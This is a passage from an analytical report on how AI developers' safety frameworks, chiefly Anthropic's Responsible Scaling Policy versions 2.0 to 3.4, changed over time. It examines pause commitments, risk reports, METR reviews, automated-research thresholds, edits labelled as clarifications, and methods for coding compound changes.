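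In the first two situations, Anthropic's text reads "we will delay", so one panel reviewer's description of a retreat to a competitor-contingent "consideration" of a pause is slightly inaccurate. The wording is firm, but the conditions may rarely hold. In Appendix A, Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, although it need not delay a model while it does so.

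The clause in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles Anthropic's old one but has more conditions. OpenAI may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is more general and allows the company to consider the risk from competitors' models when making deployment decisions.

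These clauses depend on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose a careless company's model creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and releasing a second model without safeguards would raise this to 5.5 percent. The second developer can reasonably call its contribution small. But if ten developers each add half a percentage point, the chance doubles to 10 percent. This is why the panel warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

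OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far it can lower its own safeguards, but other developers might still lower theirs in response. If safeguards were rated from 1 to 10 and a rival operated at 2, OpenAI could move from 8 to 3, which might release a third company from its own promise to stay at 7. Anthropic's conditions for delaying avoid this particular chain because a careless rival does not lower any requirement in Appendix A. However, they also don't restrain Anthropic when such a rival exists, which is the situation Anthropic expects.

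### A pause and a report have no common unit

A coder can label every change to Anthropic's policy correctly and still not know the net direction, because the totals depend on how the changes are divided into entries. The table of changes looks balanced, with two removals, two relocations and four additions. The revision would look like a large gain if the table listed each Roadmap goal separately, or a large loss if it listed each safeguard that Anthropic no longer requires.

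Version 3.0 permits Anthropic to release some models that the old text would have required it to hold back, but it forbids Anthropic to go a year without publishing a full account of its risks, which the old text allowed. Each version prohibits something the other permits, so the two are incomparable, and more careful counting would not change that. In the exchange of broader coverage for weaker safeguards, both sides could at least be expressed as harm prevented by a safeguard. This exchange lacks that common measure because a report prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

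That difference suggests a way to see what the two camps disagree about. Consider only situations in which Anthropic has a model too dangerous for the safeguards it can provide. Let h be the probability that it would have honoured the old pause. Let e be the extra probability that the new reports reveal the danger in time, and a the probability that someone then makes Anthropic stop or fix the problem. If stopping prevents the harm in either case, the exchange is a gain when

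e × a > h.

Suppose two readers both put e at 0.6 and a at 0.25, which multiply to 0.15. The first thinks Anthropic would have paused only one time in ten, so h is 0.1 and the change is a gain. The second puts h at 0.4 and sees a clear loss, even though both readers would code every commitment the same way. Williams and Freund are close to the first reader. They say they worry less than others about the lost pause partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to carry it out.

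The calculation leaves out the delays promised in Appendix A, which favour the new version. It also leaves out a disadvantage of reports that Chris Painter of METR raised in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. Everyone notices when a threshold halts development, but a series of reports could describe slowly rising danger without any single report causing alarm. This would lower *a* in the calculation, because readers get used to each new level of risk before anyone acts on it.

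### What the reports and reviews have delivered

Events since February offer some evidence about all three quantities, and the best evidence on h comes from another company. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of Astra after tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. Eleven days later it said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily. So a leading developer will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals. But the pause was partial and followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would have stopped completely, perhaps for years, without a crisis to explain the decision.

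In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the document. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and therefore revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are among the protections that Anthropic still firmly promises to maintain. Without the report, outsiders would have kept assuming that this protection was complete, which suggests that reporting is more valuable alongside firm limits than as a replacement for them.

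The February report rated the risk from automated research as very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In an outside review that May, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but said the evidence was inadequate to establish it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. The rating was probably correct, but the public text alone gave readers no good reason to believe it.

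The August report shows that an incentive to stay below a threshold can remain after the pause is removed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold version 3.0 had set for highly capable models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. There is no evidence that Anthropic adjusted the number to stay below 2, but the public wording left out how close it was.

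METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review should bring such disagreements to light, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish this one. However, METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public therefore had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

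Version 3.0 of the policy states that reviewers in a full external review may publish anything except confidential information, but the terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November reviews, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so. Those terms were better, and METR also had much deeper access. Anthropic had announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

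Critics doubt that this makes METR an effective check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Version 3.0 bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff, but it does not mention friends. METR has contradicted Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that those ties have not silenced it.

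There is less evidence about a, the chance that somebody acts on what a report reveals. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The Roadmap has produced at least one concrete result, the automated red-teaming system that met its goal early. Anthropic had started with only "moderate confidence" that it could match its public bounty programme at finding ways around its classifiers. This counts as action, but the company chose the target and judged its own success. When a report contains bad news about a model, version 3.0 leaves the decision on whether to continue with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

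## Changes presented as clarifications

Anthropic called version 3.0 of its policy a comprehensive rewrite, so readers knew to look for changed commitments. Calling an edit a clarification suggests that the old commitment already meant what the new words state. If so, the coder should enter "retained". But developers also use the word for edits that change a commitment, so the coder has to check what the old text could have meant.

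### What a clarification can do

Take the promise "We will test models before deployment", which leaves open whether internal use counts. The developer could call any of these replacements a clarification:

- "We will test models before deployment, including internal deployment" settles the ambiguity in favour of the more demanding reading.
- "We will test models before public release" also settles it, but narrows the commitment for anyone who had reasonably read it the other way.
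- "Our process includes testing models before deployment" leaves the ambiguity alone and turns the promise into a description. A developer that later stops testing could argue that the description was accurate when it was written.

On Zhu's scale, a plain statement of practice is as strong as "will", so a coder might record no loss of strength in the last case. That is usually right, because companies often write "we test" to mean they will keep testing. It is doubtful when the new wording reads more like a report of current habits.

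The developer's label cannot settle which of these has happened, because readers relied on what the developer wrote, even if it knows what it meant. The developer also has reasons to call a change a clarification. If the text always had the new meaning, then anything the developer did under the lenient reading was compliant. And because California's act requires a published justification only for a "material modification", a developer may prefer to treat a borderline edit as less than material.

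*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0, which labels some substantive changes as clarifications. In one entry, which begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic discloses that it had removed a commitment to protect against two kinds of attack under the lower standard. In another, it "clarified" the rules for trusted users by replacing intensive red-teaming with access controls and monitoring for internal use. Anthropic is open about what changed in both entries, but a coder who sorted them by their headings would misclassify both. Not every change labeled this way is a loosening, since Anthropic also described version 2.1 as clarifying its thresholds when it had added a new one.

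### The missed deadline and the insider footnote

In the review of its first year that disclosed the three-day delay, Anthropic explained that version 2.0 "clarifies the ambiguous definition of the evaluation interval" and extends it from three months to six. The definition may well have been ambiguous, since an interval can run to the start of the next round of tests or to its end. But the extension is a separate change that loosens the requirement, because no reading of "three months" allows six, and Anthropic itself had counted three extra days as falling short.

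The new definition also added some slack. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), six months of accumulated fine-tuning trigger a full assessment, which should "ideally" finish within about a month. Seven months could therefore pass between sets of results. A round that ended three weeks after the trigger would meet the one-month target, although a three-day delay had been too long under the old definition.

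The same review mentions another ambiguity. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests, and under one reading of the old policy, it also had to amend the policy. Anthropic listed the episode among its shortfalls, though it could have relied on the more lenient reading, and promised to clarify ambiguities earlier in future. This is better practice than most developers' accounts of their revisions show.

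Version 2.2 changed one footnote, which specifies the employees that the ASL-3 security standard must guard against. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and did not present it as a clarification. The previous text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

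That definition depends on access, not skill. An ordinary but disgruntled engineer who has permission to use the relevant servers now counts as sophisticated, so the standard no longer covers the risk that he copies the weights. The old text covered him unless a state had recruited him. The main list of people in scope still includes "internal employees", so a reader who missed the footnote would think the standard covered him.

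Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model. It also said its main concern at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on any question) than from theft. This may justify the edit, but it doesn't change how the edit is coded. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections later that month, so the narrower standard was the one it had to meet.

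### The five changes in version 3.1

On its website, Anthropic said its April 2026 revision made two minor updates after readers pointed out unclear language, and that neither significantly changed the substance of the policy. But the changelog inside the document lists three changes. Anthropic describes them there as "mostly clarificatory in nature" but acknowledges that one "involves some substantive changes".

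Zhu traced this pair of versions in full and found 61 commitments, of which 56 were retained, four were weakened and one was new. The marked-up copy shows all five changes. Someone who read only the website and the changelog would have missed two of them by the strict standard and one by the lenient standard.

Zhu's appendix describes those two: one concerns internal feedback on Risk Reports, and the other which internal models a report must cover. Apart from minor wording edits, only three other passages differ between version 3.1 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), so these are very probably the remaining three.

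| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on Risk Reports | "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" | Anthropic "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback" |
| Internal models that a report covers | Those with significant risks beyond "our public models" | Those with significant risks beyond models in a prior Risk Report |
| Threshold for automated research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI could replace all research staff, or has doubled the pace of progress |
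| "Highly capable" model | Could automate or greatly speed up top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI | Crosses the threshold for automated AI research |
| Pausing | Only the delays listed in Appendix A | Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too |

The change to feedback clearly loosens the requirement. Any process that satisfies the old text also satisfies the new one, but Anthropic may now collect comments from the people who drafted the report. The changelog describes this edit as a change to how the company uses internal feedback. That description directs attention to a new sentence allowing Anthropic to improve the report in response to feedback, and away from the removal of the word "separate".

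The change to the models covered is mixed. Suppose a Risk Report covers an internal model far riskier than anything Anthropic has released, and the company then builds another that is slightly riskier still. The old text would include the second model in the next report because it is far riskier than the public models, but the new text would not. Suppose instead that Anthropic releases a very risky model after its last report and has a slightly riskier one in-house. Only the new text would cover the internal model, because no earlier report covered a comparable one. Zhu codes the change as "weakened" under the rule for mixed changes, and the first situation seems more likely at a company that keeps its strongest models internal for a while.

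The new definition of "highly capable" is narrower than the old one in at least one respect. A model that transformed weapons research without speeding up AI research met the general definition in version 3.0, although Anthropic planned to test only for AI research "for now". In version 3.1 such a model falls outside the definition.

The passage on pausing comes closest to being the clarification Anthropic said it was. Anthropic was always free to pause when the policy did not require it, so stating this changes nothing. The promise to "strongly consider" pausing, however, is a weak commitment that version 3.0 lacked, which fits Zhu's code of "added". It is still weaker than version 2.2, where Anthropic wrote that it "will pause training" in defined circumstances. Over the two revisions, that duty became mostly a statement that the company is free to pause.

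### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic revised its automated research threshold twice in five months and then announced that it had met the threshold. Version 3.0's test was two years of progress in one year. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies aggregate capabilities.

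Under that reading, the threshold is reached later, and the numbers in a footnote to Anthropic's version 3.1 show by how much. If computing power for training normally grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, and this doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms improve 3 × 3 = 9 times in the year. Computing power still grows threefold, for a total of 27. Since log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5, the company makes a year and a half of progress in one year. To make two years of progress (a total of 81) with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or at three times their normal speed. This calculation is generous to the productivity reading, because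 researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

On the productivity reading, Anthropic might have met the threshold very early. A LessWrong discussion posted by wunan describes an Anthropic system card (the safety document published with a model) in which heavy users of its models reported a median productivity uplift of 2 times and an average above 3. Participants doubted the figures. METR was similarly sceptical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. A threshold that depended on such self-reports would have been unreliable and too easy to trigger.

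Anthropic is justified in calling this change a clarification. "Two years of AI progress" refers more naturally to results than to how fast people work, and the corresponding threshold in version 2.2, a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", supports that reading. Readers who preferred the productivity reading can no longer rely on it, but it was the weaker interpretation.

The same edit also replaced the baseline, a change that resolved no ambiguity in the old text. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect today if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

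For example, suppose a capability index rose by an average of 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 10 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch without much help from AI. The table assumes that AI accounts for the whole gap between the actual pace and the pace without AI, and that the acceleration looks likely to continue.

| Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
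|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 13 points a year | Not met (needs 16) | Met (needs 12) | Not met (needs 20) |
| 10 points a year | 18 points a year | Met (needs 16) | Not met (needs 20) | Not met (needs 20) |
| 10 points a year | 21 points a year | Met | Met | Met |

The first two rows show that the new baseline in version 3.1 can make the threshold trigger earlier or later. It triggers earlier if progress would otherwise be slowing down, and later if progress would otherwise be faster than in the reference years. Version 3.1 also added a separate route to the threshold, which Anthropic meets if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the cost. This addition can only make the threshold easier to reach. However, a doubling now counts only if Anthropic finds it plausible that AI is substantially responsible, rather than extra staff or computing power,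 which makes the threshold harder to reach.

Version 3.4 clearly makes the threshold harder to meet. The threshold was twice the pace expected without AI. It is now twice that pace or twice the fastest sustained pace observed before AI contributed much, whichever is higher, so it can't be lower than before. Anthropic also now requires that the trend seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, rather than that it "could lead" to it.

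Anthropic did not call this a clarification. It said it wanted to exclude cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is constant or slowing. The threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady. That reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but the excluded case is still dangerous. If AI is doing much of a company's research while growth in computing power slows, the company's progress could look ordinary, but a thief with plenty of computing power would still gain a great deal from stealing the model.

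Anthropic also made these edits to its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold on 8 June to "clarify how the threshold is operationalized", and again on 24 July to match version 3.4. Without the withdrawn texts, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the June edit only clarified the threshold.

### November 2026

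Early in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times and says that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

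Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared these findings with the wording of version 3.4 and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Her conclusion is plausible, although METR's figures do not measure exactly what the threshold describes. The policy refers to aggregate capabilities, while METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. The policy also uses a period when AI contributed little as its baseline, but AI may already have been contributing by 2025, which would make METR's baseline too fast and the true multiple larger. METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

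In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This makes the word "expect" in version 3.1 look more important than it did in April. The test in version 3.0 was whether "a model could compress" two years of progress into one, which concerns a model that exists. The test in version 3.1 is whether Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling. Under the old wording, expectations about future models would not clearly have been enough. Version 3.1, whose traced changes Zhu coded mostly as weakenings, may therefore have brought Anthropic's announcement forward, while version 3.4 may have delayed it. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

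The announcement also exposes an ambiguity that Anthropic has yet to settle. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any current model is "highly capable", and so whether Anthropic must obtain an external review yet. The ambiguity matters less for the delays in Appendix A, which apply when Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model. If a future version clarifies that only observed acceleration makes a model highly capable, coders should remember that both readings were possible in November.

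### Revising, refining and adjusting

Developers also announce changes in other terms that don't indicate their direction. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole process without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It also lowers the required destructiveness of the weapon to that of COVID-19.

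This is a mixed change. The new threshold no longer covers a model that speeds up an expert team's work on an extremely destructive weapon but cannot replace the specialist, and it now covers a model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. The new text also sets a world with the best AI of 2023 as the baseline for measuring a model's help, so the threshold does not drift upward as each generation of models becomes the standard of comparison.

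Version 3.3 also "refines" the rule on updates between Risk Reports. Previously, Anthropic had to publish a discussion when it released a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. Now the model must be significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public, including in system cards. Suppose the company releases a much stronger model after a report, analyses it in a system card, and then releases a slightly stronger one. Anthropic would have had to discuss both models under the old rule, but only has to discuss the first under the new one. This loosens the requirement, though only modestly if the system card was thorough.

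The simplest case is Microsoft's "adjusting" of its review cycle from every six months to "at least every twelve months". The old text was not ambiguous, and "at least" adds nothing because the old commitment already allowed more frequent reviews.

Microsoft cited alignment with regulatory obligations, but this does not explain why it chose to review its framework less often, at the legal minimum, because six-month reviews already satisfy the EU Code's twelve-month rule. Zhu first coded this edit as announced. After all three repeat runs of the coding disagreed, Zhu changed the code to partially announced because the change log does not give the direction of the change.

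### How American courts tell the difference

U.S. courts face the same question when a legislature amends a law and a case concerns events before the amendment. A new rule usually applies only to later events. But if the amendment clarified the old law, a court can use it to decide what the law meant all along.

*Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines* (1999) arose from a plane crash near Cali, Colombia. An international convention limited the airline's liability unless it had committed wilful misconduct, and courts disagreed about whether that required the airline to know of the danger. A later protocol used wording that did require knowledge. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit considered whether the old provision had been ambiguous, whether lawmakers had declared they were clarifying it, and whether the new wording was consistent with a reasonable reading of the old. It concluded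 that the protocol clarified the convention.

The Seventh Circuit applied the same considerations in *Middleton v. City of Chicago* (2009) and reached the opposite result. Congress had removed the time limit for claims under a law that protects the jobs of people who serve in the armed forces. The court held that the amendment changed the law, so it could not revive a claim that had already expired.

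The federal Sentencing Guidelines explicitly distinguish clarifying amendments from substantive ones. A judge who uses an older edition of the manual must still consider later amendments if they are "clarifying rather than substantive changes". Judges usually use an older edition because the current one would be harsher than the one in force at the time of the crime. The Sentencing Commission often states which kind an amendment is, but courts do not treat its statement as decisive. They also consider whether the amendment changed a guideline or only the commentary, and whether it overturned earlier decisions.

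A developer interpreting its own framework deserves less deference than a legislature or a commission, because the promise binds only the developer and no court reviews its interpretation. Coders can therefore use evidence of conduct in place of the lawmakers' declaration.

### A test for coders

An edit is a clarification, coded "retained", if the old text was ambiguous on the exact point the edit addresses, the new reading was a reasonable interpretation of the old words, and the developer had acted on that reading before the edit. Earlier wording or public statements can also serve as evidence for the third condition. If the old text was clear, or could not reasonably be read the new way, the coder should ignore the "clarification" label and compare the two versions in the usual way. If the first two conditions are met but there is no evidence for the third, the baseline is contested.

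A developer might quietly break a promise and later "clarify" that it never made the promise. Its lenient conduct should therefore count as evidence of what the original text meant only if the developer was open about that conduct at the time, so that readers could have objected.

| Edit | Was the old text ambiguous here? | Was the new reading reasonable? | Earlier conduct or wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
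| Anthropic 2.0, three months to six | No | No | Anthropic treated three extra days as a shortfall | Loosening |
| Anthropic 2.2, more insiders excluded | Barely | No | None found | Loosening |
| Anthropic 3.1, progress means aggregate capabilities | Yes | Yes | Version 2.2 used a similar measure | Clarification |
| Anthropic 3.1, new baseline for progress | No | No | None found | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.1, freedom to pause | Barely | Yes | No earlier version forbade a pause | Clarification, with a weak promise added |
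| Anthropic 3.4, second baseline | Arguably | Arguably | None found | Contested, probably a loosening |
| Microsoft, six months to twelve | No | No | None found | Loosening |

The second baseline in version 3.4 is the hardest to classify, but "loosening" is the better code. Version 3.1 described the relevant part of the threshold as a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress. Anthropic could have argued that the new baseline only spelled out the ordinary meaning of "acceleration", which excludes a constant pace. But version 3.1 also defined when that acceleration would have occurred, comparing the actual pace only with the pace expected without AI, and a definition normally overrides the everyday meaning of the term it defines.

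Two of the table's rows come from the same passage of version 3.1. In one edit, Anthropic settled a real ambiguity about what should double and changed the rate to measure it against. A coder who applied the test to the whole passage would have to label it either a clarification or a change, and either label would misdescribe part of the edit.

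## Splitting a compound change into parts

A compound change is one edit that contains several separable changes, such as Anthropic's rewording of the definition of its AI research threshold in version 3.1. An edit that looks mixed as a whole may consist of a clear tightening and a clear loosening, so a coder can often avoid mislabelling part of it by giving each part its own row.

Zhu's codebook has no general rule for splitting a compound change into parts. After the first round of coding, Zhu did split one such change, giving a disclosure sentence in xAI's August 2025 revision its own row, separate from the promise of external red-team testing. A general rule would help other coders split changes consistently.

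### The procedure

1. Restate both versions in the same fields, such as the trigger, the actor, the duty, its strength and the consequence. If a trigger offers alternatives ("A or B"), write out each one with its own safeguard.
2. Mark each field as tighter, looser, unchanged or unclear.
3. Split the change where the developer could have adopted each part alone. To check, imagine the old text with only that one edit and see whether it still makes sense.
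4. Give all the parts a shared identifier, so that anyone can put them back together.
5. Keep the original row and its code alongside the new ones.

The advice about alternatives in step 1 holds because "if A or B, then S" requires the same as "if A, then S" and "if B, then S" together. A developer that splits one threshold with two routes into two thresholds therefore doesn't change what its framework requires unless it also changes a safeguard.

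Each new row should normally be a complete commitment, with a trigger and a safeguard. If a definition shared by several safeguards has changed, the coder should give it its own row so that the change is counted only once.

Keeping the original row lets researchers calculate totals with and without the split and compare their results with studies that did not split. Zhu's published coding sheet similarly keeps the codes from earlier rounds next to the final ones.

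### Anthropic's AI research threshold in version 2.1

Zhu did not trace Anthropic's revision from 2.0 to 2.1, so there is no published code for it. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had one threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of average progress in one. It put average progress at about 35-fold a year, so the second route required 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, progress in a year.

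In version 2.1, Anthropic separated these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The table shows the results of the first two steps of the procedure. Anthropic calls the "safety case" an affirmative case, which is an argument about the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Model | Field | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automates an entry-level researcher's work | How Anthropic judges this | Performance on representative tasks | Not stated | Unclear |
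| | Minimum security | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | Unchanged |
| | Security Anthropic expects to require | Protection against theft by states | Nothing beyond ASL-3 | Looser |
| | Safety case | Expected | Promised | Tighter |
| Dramatically accelerates AI progress | Definition | Two years of progress in one | The same | Unchanged |
| | Minimum security | ASL-3 | ASL-4, which protects against theft by states | Tighter |
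| | Safety case | Expected | Expected | Unchanged |

Both versions required ASL-3 security at the lower threshold, but the level Anthropic expected to require fell. Version 2.0 called ASL-3 the minimum and said that Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". The word "especially" implies that the expectation also covered a model that could only automate a junior researcher's work. Version 2.1 removed the words "at minimum" and the expectation for such a model.

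"Weakened" is the better code for this change, though less was lost than if Anthropic had dropped a firm requirement. The choice depends on how the coder treats "expect", which Zhu's scale places below "will" but still counts as a form of commitment. A coder could object that Anthropic was only predicting what it would later decide, since it had promised in a footnote to version 2.0 to give more precise requirements once its models could do software tasks lasting two to eight hours, and version 2.1 gave them. But Anthropic had also told readers which way those requirements would probably go, and for the lower threshold they went the other way.

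The next table compares the code for the whole change with the codes for its parts, using Zhu's labels.

| Identifier | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| RD | The whole change, as one row | Weakened, flagged as mixed |
| RD-a | One threshold becomes two | Retained |
| RD-b | Anthropic no longer expects to need protection against states at the lower threshold | Weakened |
| RD-c | Anthropic promises a safety case at the lower threshold | Strengthened |
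| RD-d | Minimum security for dramatic acceleration rises from ASL-3 to ASL-4 | Strengthened |
| RD-e | The reference to representative tasks disappears | Weakened |

Coding the change as one row gives a single material change, a weakening, while splitting it into parts gives four, two in each direction. The split also reveals RD-e, which Anthropic mentions in neither of its accounts of the revision. Zhu's codebook classifies a similar loss of detail at Google as a weakening, but "indeterminate" would describe RD-e better, since Anthropic could have replaced the tasks with a stricter test or a more lenient one.

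RD-c could be split further. In Version 2.0, Anthropic expected a "strong" safety case, made with accountability for the reasoning and its implementation. Version 2.1 drops "strong" and the mention of accountability but specifies that the case must explain how Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A separate row for the dropped wording would give it too much weight, because it described something Anthropic had not yet promised to produce.

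Equal numbers of gains and losses do not mean the revision was neutral. Models approached the lower threshold first, and by February 2026 Anthropic was finding it difficult to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it. If the model had crossed it, version 2.1 would have required a safety case and the ASL-3 security Anthropic already had. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would also have expected to need protection against states.

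The gain in RD-d, by contrast, never took effect. Version 3.0 moved protection against states into non-binding recommendations more than eight months before Anthropic announced that it had met a later version of the acceleration threshold. Anthropic had also not yet written detailed criteria for ASL-4. A coder should still record RD-d as strengthened, because the code describes what version 2.1 required when Anthropic published it. The coder should record the later loss under version 3.0.

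### Parts that work only together

Some compound changes should stay in one row because one part makes no sense alone. When Meta changed its rule for High-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", it also required validated safeguards before deployment. Splitting this change would record the permission to deploy as a loosening and the validation as a tightening. But if the old rule was an absolute ban, Meta could not have added the validation requirement alone, since there would have been no deployment for it to govern. The requirement only limits the new permission, so on that reading Zhu's single row, flagged as mixed, is right. If the old rule already allowed release after mitigation, Meta could have added the requirement separately, and a split would be reasonable. A coder may therefore have to decide what the old text meant before counting the changes.

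The usual combination, a wider trigger with a softer safeguard, is a harder case. It passes the test in step 3 because a developer can always make either change without the other, but the value of each change depends on the other.

Suppose a rule requires an outside audit for large models. The rule covers 5 dangerous models, and the audit stops 80 percent of them. The developer then extends the rule to smaller models, so that it covers 20 dangerous ones, but replaces the audit with an internal review that stops only 10 percent. The table gives the number of dangerous models stopped under each combination of coverage and review.

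| | Outside audit | Internal review |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger (5 dangerous models) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Wide trigger (20 dangerous models) | 16 | 2 |

The wider trigger would have stopped 12 more models with the audit but stops only 1.5 more with the internal review, so the coder cannot assign it a fixed value. If the review caught nothing, the wider trigger would stop no additional models. Entering one change as "strengthened" and the other as "weakened" suggests that they cancel out, although the whole revision halves the number of dangerous models stopped, from 4 to 2. This problem arises before the choice of weights in the earlier example of three models at level 3 or six at level 2, because fixed weights for the trigger and the safeguard cannot represent a gain that depends on both.

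The parts of Anthropic's version 2.1 depend on each other much less. Security measures protect against theft, while the safety case concerns the model's own behaviour, so a commitment to make that case is worth about the same at any security level. Each row also keeps its trigger and safeguard together. Row RD-d, for example, pairs dramatic acceleration with ASL-4.

The same revision contains an exchange that is less suited to splitting. According to the changelog, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic could have made the new promise and kept the old one, so the parts are separable. But the new promise partly replaces the old one, so separate rows for the loss and the gain would make both look larger than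 they were. Reporting the parts alongside the original row avoids this. It also keeps a record of the loss, since the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise but not the dropped commitment.

### How row size changes the totals

Splitting compound changes alters a study's totals even when everyone agrees about the text. With one row per commitment, Zhu found that developers' accounts did not identify 252 of 392 changes, or 64 percent. Grouping the same changes by framework section gives 170 rows and lowers the rate to 49 percent.

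The fall from 64 to 49 percent comes partly from the rule for combining changes, which counts a section as identified if the developer's account identifies any change in it. If a section contains three changes and the account identifies one, counting by commitment gives two unidentified changes, while counting by section gives no unidentified sections. Zhu also tried a majority rule, which treats a section as unidentified if the account leaves out more than half of its changes, and the rate was 58 percent. So 9 of the 15 percentage points depend on whether one identified change is enough for a whole section.

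Both units are valid. A security researcher who relies on one particular promise wants to know how likely a change to it is to go unmentioned, and the rate by commitment is closer to that. The rate by section is more useful to someone deciding which sections to reread after a revision.

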